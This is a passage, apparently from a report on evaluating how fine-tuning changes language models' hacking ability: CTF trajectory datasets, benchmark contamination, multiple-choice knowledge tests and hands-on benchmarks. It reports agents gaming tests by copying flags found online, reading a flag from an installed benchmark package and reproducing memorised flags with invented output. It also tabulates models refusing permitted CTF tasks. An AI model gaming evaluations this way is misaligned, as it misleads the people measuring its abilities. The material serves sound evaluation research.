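| Qwen3 8B | 43 (13.3%) | 61 (18.9%) | 75 (23.2%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 65 (20.1%) | 83 (25.7%) | 94 (29.1%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 71 (22.0%) | 103 (31.9%) | 108 (33.4%) |

Among these models, the 32B model gained the most from Cyber-Zero, at 11.4 points. The older Qwen2.5 models gained between 4.6 and 10.8 points.

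The most striking change was in SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model specialised in software engineering, which went from 0% to 16.7%. Before the new training, it failed to follow basic instructions, so much of its improvement may come from learning to use the scaffold. The same could be true of the other models to a lesser degree, because Zhuo and colleagues tested them in essentially the same scaffold format as the training data. Testing the models in an unfamiliar scaffold would show how much of the gain is hacking skill.

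Cyber-Zero's results also depended on how many challenges the data covered. With trajectories from only 10% of the challenges, the 14B model scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below its 60.4% before fine-tuning. With trajectories from all of them, it scored 73.6%. Using three trajectories per written solution instead of one raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9%. Both comparisons increased the amount of data, so neither shows whether it is better to add new challenges or more attempts at old ones. Testing that would require varying the number of challenges while keeping the number of trajectories fixed.

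### Faulty challenges in the test sets

While preparing their tests, Zhuo and colleagues found faults in about 6% of the existing challenges (20 of 340, by the list in their appendix). Nine were in InterCode-CTF, where seven tasks depended on servers that no longer worked and two required reading an image, which a text-only model can't do. Ten tasks in NYU CTF Bench lacked files or configuration details, and the researchers could repair only two. They also repaired the last fault, a wrong server name found only in the redistributed copy of Cybench they were using. They excluded the 17 tasks they couldn't repair, which left 323.

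No model can solve a broken task, so leaving broken tasks in a test makes gains look smaller. After CTF-Dojo training, the 32B model solved 32 more tasks, which is 9.9% of the 323 working tasks but 9.4% of all 340.

### What the success filters confirm

CTF-Dojo ran the teacher models' commands and recorded the output from real programs. It kept only attempts that captured the flag, so each one is known to have reached its goal.

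Cyber-Zero's filter gives weaker evidence that a trajectory's steps work. It checks that the trajectory contains the flag from the written solution and is formatted correctly, and a language model then judges whether the trajectory agrees with the solution. However, the simulated computer already had the flag, so it could reveal the flag in response to a command that would have failed on a real machine, and the trajectory could still pass.

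Even so, models trained on this data solved more real, running challenges, so much of what they learned must have been correct. This is evidence for the quality of the dataset as a whole, but not of any single trajectory. At 32B, the model trained on CTF-Dojo came within five tasks of the one trained on Cyber-Zero, with about a twentieth of the trajectories. Real execution may well make each trajectory more valuable, but the two datasets also differ in their challenges, teachers and hints. The smaller models did clearly better with the larger, simulated set.

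Neither filter shows that the model used the skill a challenge was meant to exercise. The model might have found the flag in an exposed file, remembered a published solution or guessed. CTF-Dojo creates a new flag for each attempt where a challenge allows it, which prevents a model from recalling the flag but doesn't prevent the other shortcuts. Milner and colleagues criticise CTF-Dojo for never examining how a model obtained the flag. On other challenges, they found that only 72.9% of 1,056 recovered flags came from an executed attack.

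Shortcuts matter more in training data than in a single test, because fine-tuning makes a model more likely to repeat them. If the test challenges allow similar shortcuts, the fine-tuned model's score will rise even if the model has become no better at attacking systems.

### What an evaluator should record

An evaluator can't interpret a gain from training on trajectory data without knowing where the tasks came from and what the filter removed. The two datasets compare as follows.

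| | CTF-Dojo | Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source competitions | 50, from 2011 to 2025 | 543, from 2017 to 2025 |
| Distinct tasks | 274 solved, out of 658 | 4,610 before filtering |
| Trajectories used | 486 | 9,464 |
| Teacher models | DeepSeek-V3-0324, Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| Help for the teacher | Written solutions for 150 challenges, without flags | Hints from the simulated computer |
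| Success filter | Flag captured in a running challenge | Flag matches the written solution; format check; model's judgement |

Others can use the competition names to check for overlap with the test tasks. The choice of teacher matters because the fine-tuned model learns the teacher's habits as well as its skills, and because a stronger teacher would solve challenges that these two could not. The number of distinct tasks indicates variety better than the number of trajectories, since several attempts at one challenge may differ very little.

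As with Primus-Reasoning, filtering by success removes much of the hardest material, so an evaluator should calculate each skill's share of the data after filtering. In CTF-Dojo, cryptography made up 35% of the available challenges but 51% of the solved ones. Binary exploitation (taking control of a compiled program through its flaws) fell from 25% to 7%, because the teachers solved only 20 of its 163 challenges. Only eight of the solved challenges concerned web applications. A model could therefore gain many points overall while learning little about binary exploitation or attacking web applications, both of which are important in real attacks.

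Documentation of the data should also include the number of failed attempts for each skill, so that readers can tell whether a skill's small share of the data is due to a lack of challenges or a weak teacher model. Binary exploitation had a small share because the teacher model was weak at it, whereas the archive had only 21 web application challenges.

It is unclear from these details how the data affects a model's willingness to help with attacks, and the gains reported for CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero are all in tasks solved. Training on successful trajectories, like training on question-and-answer pairs about attacks, could plausibly weaken a model's refusals outside the exercises too.

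## Keeping test tasks out of the training data

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, or in what the model can look up during the test. It lets a model score well without the skill the test should measure. The gains from CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero are therefore evidence of new skill only if the fine-tuned models were not trained on the test challenges or their solutions. All three test sets in those studies are public, and so are many of the solutions.

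### How test tasks reach a model

Participants publish written solutions, or write-ups, after a CTF competition, and these end up in pre-training data. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated hacking tests, describes models that write out an entire attempt in one reply, invent the computer's output and finish with a memorised flag. Similarly, Milner and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro described an InterCode-CTF challenge as "well-known" and produced the correct flag even though it could not download the program it needed for the task.

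Adaptation data can contain test tasks even when the developer has tried to remove them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, word for word in one of the model's reinforcement learning datasets. The developers had filtered their data and used ZebraLogic to report the model's ability, and they have since corrected the mistake. Some contamination is deliberate. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists training on benchmark items to climb a leaderboard as a common cause.

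A model with internet access can also find solutions during the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, searched the logs of its own evaluations and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 had solved some Cybench challenges by finding flags or write-ups online. Cutting off internet access doesn't always prevent this, since in another case agents found a Cybench solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

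Repeated tuning against the same test set inflates scores even when no test tasks are in the training data. A developer who tests many versions of a model on the same tasks and keeps the best one is selecting partly for luck. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each has a 30% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. The best of the ten will score about 41% on average, 11 points above their true success rate.

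### Why fine-tuning makes the problem worse

Public challenges are the natural source of both training and test tasks, because they come with a known answer and often a worked solution. So two collections can easily contain the same challenge. When OpenAI prepared its hacking exercises for gpt-oss, it found that a few Cybench challenges were also in its other sets.

If the starting model memorised a write-up in pre-training, the fine-tuned model probably retains it, so both scores rise by about the same amount and the measured gain changes little. A test task in the adaptation data helps only the fine-tuned model, which inflates the gain. If 10% of the test tasks are in the adaptation data, and the starting model solves 20% of those while the fine-tuned model solves them all, contamination could account for up to 8 points of the gain. For comparison, the 32B model in CTF-Dojo gained about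 10 points in total.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its starting model may not completely cancel out contamination from pre-training. The starting model may have memorized a solution but be unable to use the scaffold well enough to carry it out. Training on other challenges can improve its use of the scaffold enough for it to solve the task with the memorized solution.

### How OpenAI divided its challenges

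The standard precaution is to divide the tasks into three sets before training. The model learns from the training set. The developer uses the validation set to make choices, such as when to stop training, and uses the test set only at the end. If the test set influences any earlier choice, it is no longer held out.

For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues gathered public challenges from competitions including CSAW, SEKAI and Google CTF, and sorted them into high-school, collegiate, professional and uncategorised groups. They trained on the 264 challenges outside the professional group. They used Cybench, without the overlapping challenges, as the validation set for early stopping, which means ending training when the validation score stops improving. They kept the professional challenges for the final test and added five cyber ranges, which are a different kind of task.

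The model could browse the web, so the researchers had to keep it away from published solutions. They used o3 to search for every domain with write-ups or source code for the challenges, repeated the search a few times and blocked the domains it found. They also blocked any page containing a challenge's flag or its name, except for a few names that are ordinary security terms. They saw no cheating through the browser. Blocking matters during training as well as testing, because the model might otherwise have learned mainly to search for write-ups.

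This design is careful but has gaps. The researchers split their own challenges by difficulty, so a professional challenge may share authors and style with some training challenges. Using Cybench scores to decide when to stop training biases those scores. Blocking websites also doesn't remove any write-ups already in gpt-oss's pre-training data.

### Reused challenges against live ones

One way to avoid published solutions is to test models on challenges that are still in use. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in live competitions through software that sits between the agents and the competition's website. The agents play as one team, and the software forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge, so they barely disturb the human contest. Each agent sees only its own progress and has to solve every challenge itself.

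Lee and colleagues tested three models, each in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. The live challenges came from five competitions in July and August 2025. For comparison, the researchers used 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. Each model had three attempts per challenge, at up to about $3 each, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded (pass@3). The total of 176 live challenges and the solve counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

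| Model | Scaffold | Live challenges (of 176) | NYU tasks (of 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 17 (9.7%) | 35 (19.4%) |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 26 (14.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 9 (5.1%) | 22 (12.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 19 (10.6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 12 (6.8%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 10 (5.7%) | 23 (12.8%) |

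The six combinations averaged 14.4% on the NYU tasks and 6.3% on the live challenges, and each did at least twice as well on the NYU tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 8.2 points. Even if all six had solved exactly the same challenges, and so counted as a single test, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 points.

Contamination is a plausible cause. According to the developers, the training data of all three models ends after 2023 but before the live events, so it could include write-ups of any NYU task but not of the live challenges.

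Differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions using weights from CTFtime, a site that rates events based on participation, results and votes. The live events have an average weight of 39.6 and the NYU events 31.6, so the live challenges were probably somewhat harder. These weights are crude because they describe whole events. One of the hardest events, SekaiCTF, supplied 37 of the live challenges, and five of the six combinations earned no rank there. Excluding SekaiCTF would raise the live average only to just under 8%. The researchers accept that they cannot separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

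They also told two of the models, in the D-CIPHER scaffold, not to use any pre-trained knowledge of the task. The number of NYU tasks solved fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence of memorised solutions, because chance could explain much of the drop and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate security knowledge.

The effect of web search is clearer. With a search tool, D-CIPHER's average on the NYU tasks rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 solves out of 540. The logs showed that the agent copied a flag in 63 cases and used a write-up in eight. These 71 cases of cheating could account for all 62 additional solves. In the most blatant case, an agent installed a Python package for the benchmark and read the flag from it.

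However, the agent's instructions required every plan to begin with a web search, and an example plan suggested looking for "solutions". Agents without such instructions probably cheat less often. CAISI found successful lookups in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs, even though its instructions had not forbidden them. Among the 1,056 recovered flags that Milner and colleagues traced, only 17 came from memory or an outside source. Their method can miss contamination, though, because a model that remembers an attack from a write-up and carries it out leaves much the same trace as one that works out the attack itself.

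Using live competitions to measure the effect of fine-tuning would require entering the starting model and the fine-tuned model in the same events, because solutions appear soon afterwards. It would also take many events, because a 6% solve rate on 176 challenges yields only about 11 solves, which makes a modest gain hard to distinguish from luck.

### What each defence leaves open

Most developers search their training data for copies of test tasks. Exact matching looks for shared strings, such as 13 words in a row, while methods such as MinHash look for near-duplicates. Both miss a task with the same content in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues collected pairs of such tasks, one from Olmo 3's data and one from either of two programming benchmarks, then ran several published filters on them. The best filter removed 6.5% of the pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% for one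 benchmark and 0.6% for the other. CTF challenges are probably just as hard to filter, since many use the same trick with a different story.

Splitting by competition puts all of a competition's challenges and write-ups in either the training set or the test set. Splitting by date reserves later challenges for the test set. Together, these splits should keep solutions to the test challenges out of the adaptation data. To keep them out of the pre-training data as well, the test challenges must also be newer than the starting model's training data. Outsiders usually cannot verify the cutoff date a developer reports for that data. A new challenge may also reuse an old trick, especially when the same people run a competition every year.

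Private tasks have no public write-ups. The security company XBOW commissioned original challenges from penetration-testing firms and kept them confidential until it released its benchmark. Private tasks lose this protection once they are released. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that copies of new benchmarks spread quickly, and that even benchmarks with restricted access can leak through combined datasets or distillation.

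Secrecy also cannot protect a task built from public material. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that a private test set blocks only one of five routes to contamination, the direct exposure of the tasks themselves. For example, a model may already know a published vulnerability from advisories and analyses, even if the exercise that uses it is secret.

A canary string is a distinctive marker that benchmark creators put in their files so that developers can find them and filter them out of training data (*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, 2026). It works only if developers look for it. Participants' write-ups and trajectories recorded from the challenge usually won't contain the string, so filtering for it will miss them.

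Rewriting a task can show whether a model relies on the task's exact wording. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) took 16 Python challenges that leading models could already solve, produced 24 versions of each, including the original, and tested 13 model configurations on them. Renaming parts of the code made little difference, and adding one kind of useless code left average scores above 88%. Adding four kinds together lowered the average to 64%, and using a tool that scrambles the program lowered it to 28%.

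Scrambled code is harder to understand even for a model that has never seen the original, so these drops do not prove contamination. High scores do not rule out contamination either, because every version keeps the original exploit, and a model that learned it from a write-up can use it again.

Evaluators also need to restrict what a model can reach during the test. For cyber tests, CAISI now allows software installation and a short list of approved sites. But such lists can fail in ordinary ways. According to Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, one evaluator's list of sites for installing software included GitHub, through which the model could reach the solutions. Even a stricter list might have allowed the Python package that gave D-CIPHER its flag.

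Evaluators therefore need to check the logs as well. CAISI uses language models to flag suspicious runs and found that the models were more reliable when they were given the intended solution. Logs may not be enough if an agent breaks out of the test environment. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring the environment's boundary separately, partly because an investigation of July's attack on Hugging Face found altered transcripts.

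Researchers rarely report which of these precautions they took. Angulo and colleagues examined one test in each of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. Only 5% of these documents fully described the controls against direct exposure, and none addressed all five routes. Angulo and colleagues propose reporting a status for each route with every score, with "unknown" allowed. This would suit fine-tuning studies, since researchers can check the adaptation data but often know nothing about the starting model's pre-training data.

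### Reporting gains at three distances

No defence is certain to keep every test task out of the training data, so a single overall gain is hard to interpret. Testing both models on tasks with three levels of similarity to the adaptation data is more informative.

| Distance | Test tasks | What could produce a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | Unused challenges from the competitions in the adaptation data | Security skill, practice with CTFs and the scaffold, familiarity with the authors' style and favourite tricks |
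| New source | Later challenges from competitions and authors outside the adaptation data | Security skill, practice with CTFs and the scaffold |
| New kind of task | Cyber ranges or flaws in real software | Security skill, better general handling of long tasks |

Fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's scores on tasks from the same source as its training data without improving its scores on tasks from other sources. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related benchmark. Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so the related benchmark may have been too hard to show a small improvement. Even so, if one collection of CTF challenges is randomly split into training and test sets, a model's test score could easily rise without the model getting better at challenges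 from elsewhere.

The professional challenges in the gpt-oss study fall somewhere between tasks from the same source as the training data and tasks from a new source. The cyber ranges are clearly a new kind of task, but no model solved any of them without hints, so they could not have revealed a small gain. CTF-Dojo's three test sets contain only CTF challenges, so they don't measure performance on a new kind of task.

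Researchers should fix all three sets before training and report the starting and fine-tuned models' scores on each, with the number of tasks. Choosing sets on which the starting model scores about the same makes the gains easier to compare, because a gain in percentage points depends on how hard the tasks are. Suppose the starting model scores 30% on all three sets, and fine-tuning adds 15 points on the same source, 6 on a new source and 1 on a new kind of task. Most of the 15-point gain then probably comes from familiarity with the competitions in that source. A security team preparing for one of those competitions might be satisfied, but someone assessing the risk of real attacks should give more weight to the 1-point gain, if that set is large enough to measure it.

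## Testing knowledge with multiple-choice questions

The simplest way to check whether fine-tuning has taught a model anything about security is to ask it multiple-choice questions. An evaluator doesn't need to run programs, a scaffold or a judge model, and can put thousands of questions to both the starting model and the fine-tuned model. The score is the share of correct answers. With four options and one right answer, random guessing scores about 25%.

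### Where the questions come from

*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write questions from over 100,000 pages of standards, research papers and books. The model wrote ten questions for every 8,000 tokens, about 11,000 in all. Human reviewers and another model removed about 4% of them as ungrammatical or off-topic. Three models then checked the answers to the remaining questions, and experts spent more than 200 hours on the questions the models flagged.

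The experts found questions with several right answers, questions about figures that the reader couldn't see, and mistakes copied from respected sources. Other answers were outdated. For example, Apache was the dominant web server in 2015, but Nginx had overtaken it by 2024. This check could have missed wrong answers that all three models accepted, and Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the final 10,000 questions still have faults. They also published smaller sets of 80, 500 and 2,000 questions, and experts verified every answer in the two smallest.

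Thirty people took the 80-question version, which they were supposed to answer without outside help. The researchers disqualified two beginners who had used GPT-3.5, after noticing that their wrong answers mostly matched the model's. The 19 experienced participants' individual scores average about 75%, although the paper gives 72%. The highest score among them was 88.75%.

For *CyberCertBench*, Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer (2026) collected 437 questions written for people from websites where candidates for professional certificates share exam material. They checked every answer by hand and corrected or removed the doubtful ones. The questions cover Cisco networking, Fortinet's security products, and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power grids. The paper uses the usual pass mark of around 80% as the human standard. Because the source websites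 are public, the questions may well be in models' pre-training data. Candidates also tend to share the questions they found hard or surprising, so the collection isn't a random sample of the exams.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a 2024 benchmark by Nathaniel Li, Pan and colleagues, covers biological, chemical and cyber security. It is designed to measure the potential for malicious use and to test unlearning, which is training that removes chosen knowledge from a model. A security team would normally welcome a higher score on CyberMetric, but a higher score on WMDP's cyber questions would be a reason to test the fine-tuned model's hands-on ability. It would not be evidence that the model had become more willing to help an attacker.

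The table shows the best published scores on CyberMetric and CyberCertBench. The newest models in it date from 2025, so today's best models may score higher.

| Question set | Questions | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric-80 | 80 | 100% | Llama 3.1 405B |
| CyberMetric-10000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | GPT-4o |
| Cisco certificates | 200 | 91.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fortinet security products | 141 | 62.4% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 |
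| Fortinet operational technology | 43 | 88.4% | GPT-5 and two others |
| ISA/IEC 62443 (industrial security standard) | 53 | 81.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

### Tests that are too easy

CyberMetric-80 has become too easy for measuring most gains from fine-tuning. Keppler and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, already scores 97.5% on it without security training. The model misses only two questions, so fine-tuning could add at most 2.5 points. Most of the questions cover basic facts, such as the purpose of a web application firewall.

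The certificate questions leave more room for improvement. Llama 3.1 8B scores 54.5% on the Cisco set and 41.8% on the one on Fortinet's security products. The hardest questions require exact knowledge of one company's settings or one standard's terminology, which a model could plausibly learn from a small, specialised dataset. Scoring adds to the difficulty, because some questions have several right options and a model gets credit only if it picks all of them and nothing else. If a question asks for two options out of five, there are ten possible pairs, so a random guess is right 10% of the time.

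Keppler and colleagues also made a harder version by removing every question that at least two of three small models answered correctly, which left 220 of the 437 questions. The average score of Ministral 3B fell from 62% to 18%, but part of that drop was caused by the filtering itself, because Ministral 3B was one of the three models used for it.

The same effect could mislead a fine-tuning study. Suppose an evaluator removes every question that the starting model answers correctly, and that the model was only guessing on the rest. Its score on the remaining questions is then zero. A fine-tuned model that had learned nothing and guessed again would get about a quarter of them right, so it would appear to have gained about 25 points. The filter should therefore use models that are not part of the comparison.

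### The CyberLLMInstruct scores

The best-known claim that pseudo-malicious data improves models' knowledge comes from CyberLLMInstruct. ElZemity and colleagues fine-tuned seven open-weight models on this dataset and tested them on CyberMetric. They reported the highest accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 81.25% to 92.50% on 80 questions and from 71.25% to 88.50% on 10,000. Phi 3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, rose from 5.00% to 53.75% on the 80 questions.

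However, these figures are unreliable. All 28 scores reported after fine-tuning (seven models on four question sets) also appear in the original CyberMetric results, in the same columns but under other models' names. The table shows the matches for the scores above.

| Score in the CyberLLMInstruct study | Value | Model with that score in CyberMetric |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before, 80 questions | 81.25% | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
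| Llama 3.1 8B after, 80 questions | 92.50% | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct |
| Llama 3.1 8B before, 10,000 questions | 71.25% | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| Llama 3.1 8B after, 10,000 questions | 88.50% | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Phi 3 Mini before, 80 questions | 5.00% | Phi 3 Mini |
| Phi 3 Mini after, 80 questions | 53.75% | Phi-2 and Llama3-ChatQA 8B |

Some scores could match by coincidence on 80 questions, where only 81 scores are possible, but coincidence can't plausibly explain a full set of matches on 10,000 questions. The scores before fine-tuning also match, apart from two swapped digits, though for three of the seven models the matching score belongs to a different model. A mistake in assembling the results is one possible cause. Until someone repeats the test and publishes the individual answers, the study is not evidence that CyberLLMInstruct improves security knowledge. Its safety scores come from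 different tests, so this problem doesn't directly affect them.

The choice of baseline would be a problem even if the scores were sound. CyberMetric reports that the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had only pre-training, scores 38.75% on the 80 questions, while the Instruct version scores 81.25%. A gain for "Llama 3 8B" could therefore look very large or quite small depending on which version a study uses as its baseline.

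Keppler and colleagues provide a better baseline for Llama 3.1 8B. They tested it on the same 80 questions without fine-tuning, and it scored 92.5%, the same as the score reported after fine-tuning. They put five worked examples before each question and set the model to give its most probable answer. Tihanyi and colleagues sampled answers at random according to the model's probabilities, and say that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points. Llama 2 70B scored 75.0% in Tihanyi and colleagues' test and 86.2% in Keppler and colleagues' test. The two groups may have used different versions of that model, but a change of method could well raise a score by as much as the 11 points claimed for fine-tuning.

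### How a model scores below chance

The CyberMetric results list Phi 3 Mini at 5.00% on the 80-question test and 4.80% on the 10,000-question test. Lack of knowledge can't explain scores this low. A model that guessed on all 80 questions would get about 20 right, and its chance of getting four or fewer would be roughly two in a million. Most likely, the grading software couldn't find an answer in most of the model's replies, perhaps because the model wrote an explanation instead of giving a letter.

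If the software marks unreadable replies as wrong, the score is a product:

Score = share of readable answers × accuracy on readable answers

Models about the size of Phi 3 Mini, such as Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, score around 84% on CyberMetric-80 when they see worked examples first. Suppose Phi 3 Mini can answer 80% of the questions correctly, but only 6% of its replies are readable. It would score about 5%. If fine-tuning raised the readable share to 67% without teaching the model any security, its score would rise to nearly 54%.

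Such a large effect is realistic. Instruction training raised Llama 3 8B's score from 38.75% to 81.25%, and there is a similar gap between the base model of Google's Gemma 7B (42.50%) and a later instruction-trained version (82.50%). This kind of training mainly teaches a model how to respond to requests, so it is unlikely to have doubled either model's knowledge of security. Training on an equally large set of questions and answers on any subject might have a similar effect on a model that handles the format badly.

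Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers harder to score. Training on long explanations may teach it to discuss all four options without choosing one, and its low score would then hide a real gain in knowledge.

### Scoring the answers reliably

The evaluator can score a model without reading its reply by comparing the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D as the next word, and taking the most probable letter as the model's answer. Every question then gets a readable answer, and a model without the relevant knowledge scores about 25%. The method requires access to the probabilities, which is easy with open-weight models but often impossible with commercial ones. It also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers, so it may underestimate models that rely on reasoning.

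When the model does write a reply, the prompt should specify where the answer goes, and the same software should read both models' replies. In the Stanford AIMS Lab's example from CTI-Bench, the prompt asks for a single letter on the last line. But a readable answer can still be scored incorrectly. The lab also shows a question that asks which measure aims to create a list of allowed inputs. All five models listed chose "Use canonicalized data", but the official answer is "Assume all input is malicious", which is arguably a reason to make such a list rather than a way of making one. An expert should check any question that every model gets wrong, because the answer key may be wrong.

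Shuffling the options reduces the effect of a model's preference for certain letters. CyberMetric spreads its correct answers evenly over the four positions, so a model that always picks A scores no better than chance. The preference can still affect individual questions, and fine-tuning may change it. A stricter test asks each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses at random each time would then pass 0.4% of the questions instead of 25%. A model that has memorised only the letter of the correct answer would also fail, but one that has memorised the text would still pass.

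Whichever method they choose, evaluators should report correct, wrong and unreadable answers separately for both models. If 94% of the starting model's answers were unreadable, readers would know to disregard the gain. Discarding unreadable answers, like discarding refused tasks, only partly solves the problem, because those questions may be harder than the rest. Giving both models the same five worked examples would prevent much of the problem.

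### From knowledge to hands-on ability

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines hands-on exercises with three knowledge tests: SecEval, CyberMetric and 2,500 questions from CTI-Bench. It reports a gap between knowledge and practice, which fits the results of other studies. GPT-4.1 scores 96.2% on CyberMetric-80 but solved at most 17 of 176 challenges in the live competitions that CTFusion used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has the best score on the industrial security standard, solved nine.

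The three Qwen3 models from the CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero experiments allow a closer comparison, because Keppler and colleagues tested the knowledge of models with the same names and sizes.

| Model | CyberMetric-80 | Cisco certificates | CTF tasks solved before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 95.0% | 67.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.8% | 74.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.0% | 79.0% | 22.0% |

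The three models score almost the same on CyberMetric-80, although the largest solves far more CTF tasks than the smallest. The Cisco questions rank the models in the same order as the CTF tasks do, so a harder knowledge test may help predict CTF performance. But larger models tend to do better on both kinds of test, and results from three models in one family can't show that teaching a model more facts would make it better at attacking systems.

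A model's score on multiple-choice questions is probably only weakly connected to its performance in penetration-testing exercises. In an exercise, the model has to find a solution without being shown the right answer among several options. The subjects also differ. Only 1,000 of CyberMetric's 10,000 questions are about penetration testing, while 1,500 are about compliance and disaster recovery. If fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on the penetration-testing questions from 60% to 90% and changed nothing else, its total score would rise by only 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning on compliance manuals could easily raise the total by more.

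Knowledge tests are still useful when missing facts are the likely problem. If a model fails an exercise on industrial equipment and also answers few questions about the relevant standard correctly, training on more documents about that standard may help. If it answers them well, practice with running systems is probably a better use of training time. The tests also take little enough compute to repeat for every version of a dataset, as Trend Micro's researchers did to check whether removing duplicates helped. They can also reveal forgetting, since a clear drop in correct answers without a rise in unreadable ones suggests that fine-tuning has damaged the starting model's knowledge.

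## Testing hands-on ability and scoring the attempts

Evaluators measure practical skill by giving a model a scaffold and a target and checking whether it reaches a goal. These tests range from small puzzles to simulated company networks. The size of a gain from fine-tuning depends on how difficult the tasks are, how many attempts the evaluator allows, and what counts as a success.

### CTF challenges

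A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge usually has one deliberate flaw, in a program or website small enough to read in full. The strongest models solve nearly all of the 40 challenges in Cybench, which come from four competitions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench challenges, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. They counted refusals as failures. The table lists refusals separately from other failures, using attempt counts calculated from the published rates.

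| Model | Solved | Refused | Other failures | Share solved | Share solved, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 94% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 101 | 0 | 16 | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 | 79% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 | 66% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 | 9% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 | 0% | – |

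GPT-5.5 solved every Cybench challenge it didn't refuse, so the benchmark can hardly distinguish it from a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved every challenge it didn't refuse, perhaps because it attempted only easier ones, but its refusals left it with one of the lowest scores. Removing the refusals could raise such a score greatly.

Cybench is still useful for weaker models such as Qwen3 32B, which solved only seven of the 40 challenges even after CTF-Dojo training. How close a test is to saturation depends on the starting model, so the evaluator should run that model first and choose tests on which it scores well above zero and well below 100%.

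NYU CTF Bench has 200 challenges from New York University's annual competition. Running all of them is expensive, so Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, selected 50 of varied difficulty and called the set CTFTiny. The best model they tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 38 of them (76%). In a 2026 study by Milner and colleagues, six newer models had a median score of 86%, so leading models are also close to saturating this smaller set.

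Models are nearing the maximum score on private challenges too. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert tier of tasks from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. The Decoder reports that every leading model has fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026.

A high average can hide a skill that has not improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on single challenges in network attacks and vulnerability research. On evading detection, it scored 52%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. A fine-tuning study should therefore report a score for each category as well as the total.

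### Flaws in real software

Real software has far more code than a CTF challenge, and nobody designed its flaws to be found. *CyberGym* (2025) presents a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 projects. The model receives the source code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. A checker runs the input on the vulnerable and repaired versions of the program, and accepts it if only the vulnerable version crashes.

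The best systems solved about 20% of the tasks in 2025. By November 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached 85.3%, according to Ding and Wu (2026) in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They also checked whether each accepted input triggered the intended flaw. In one task, the model's input crashed a different part of a font library, but it passed because the repaired version happened to fix that flaw too. Counting only inputs that triggered the intended flaw lowered the score to 78.8%. A language model made many of these judgements, and Ding and Wu say the verdicts still need independent validation.

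The audit also found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks. In 110 of these, the description and the patch both pointed to the wrong flaw. In others, the repaired version still contained a flaw that matched the description, so a correct input could crash both versions and fail the check. GLM-5.3 passed 90% of the tasks without such problems and 69% of the rest. Fine-tuning this model can therefore raise its score on the sound tasks by only about 10 points.

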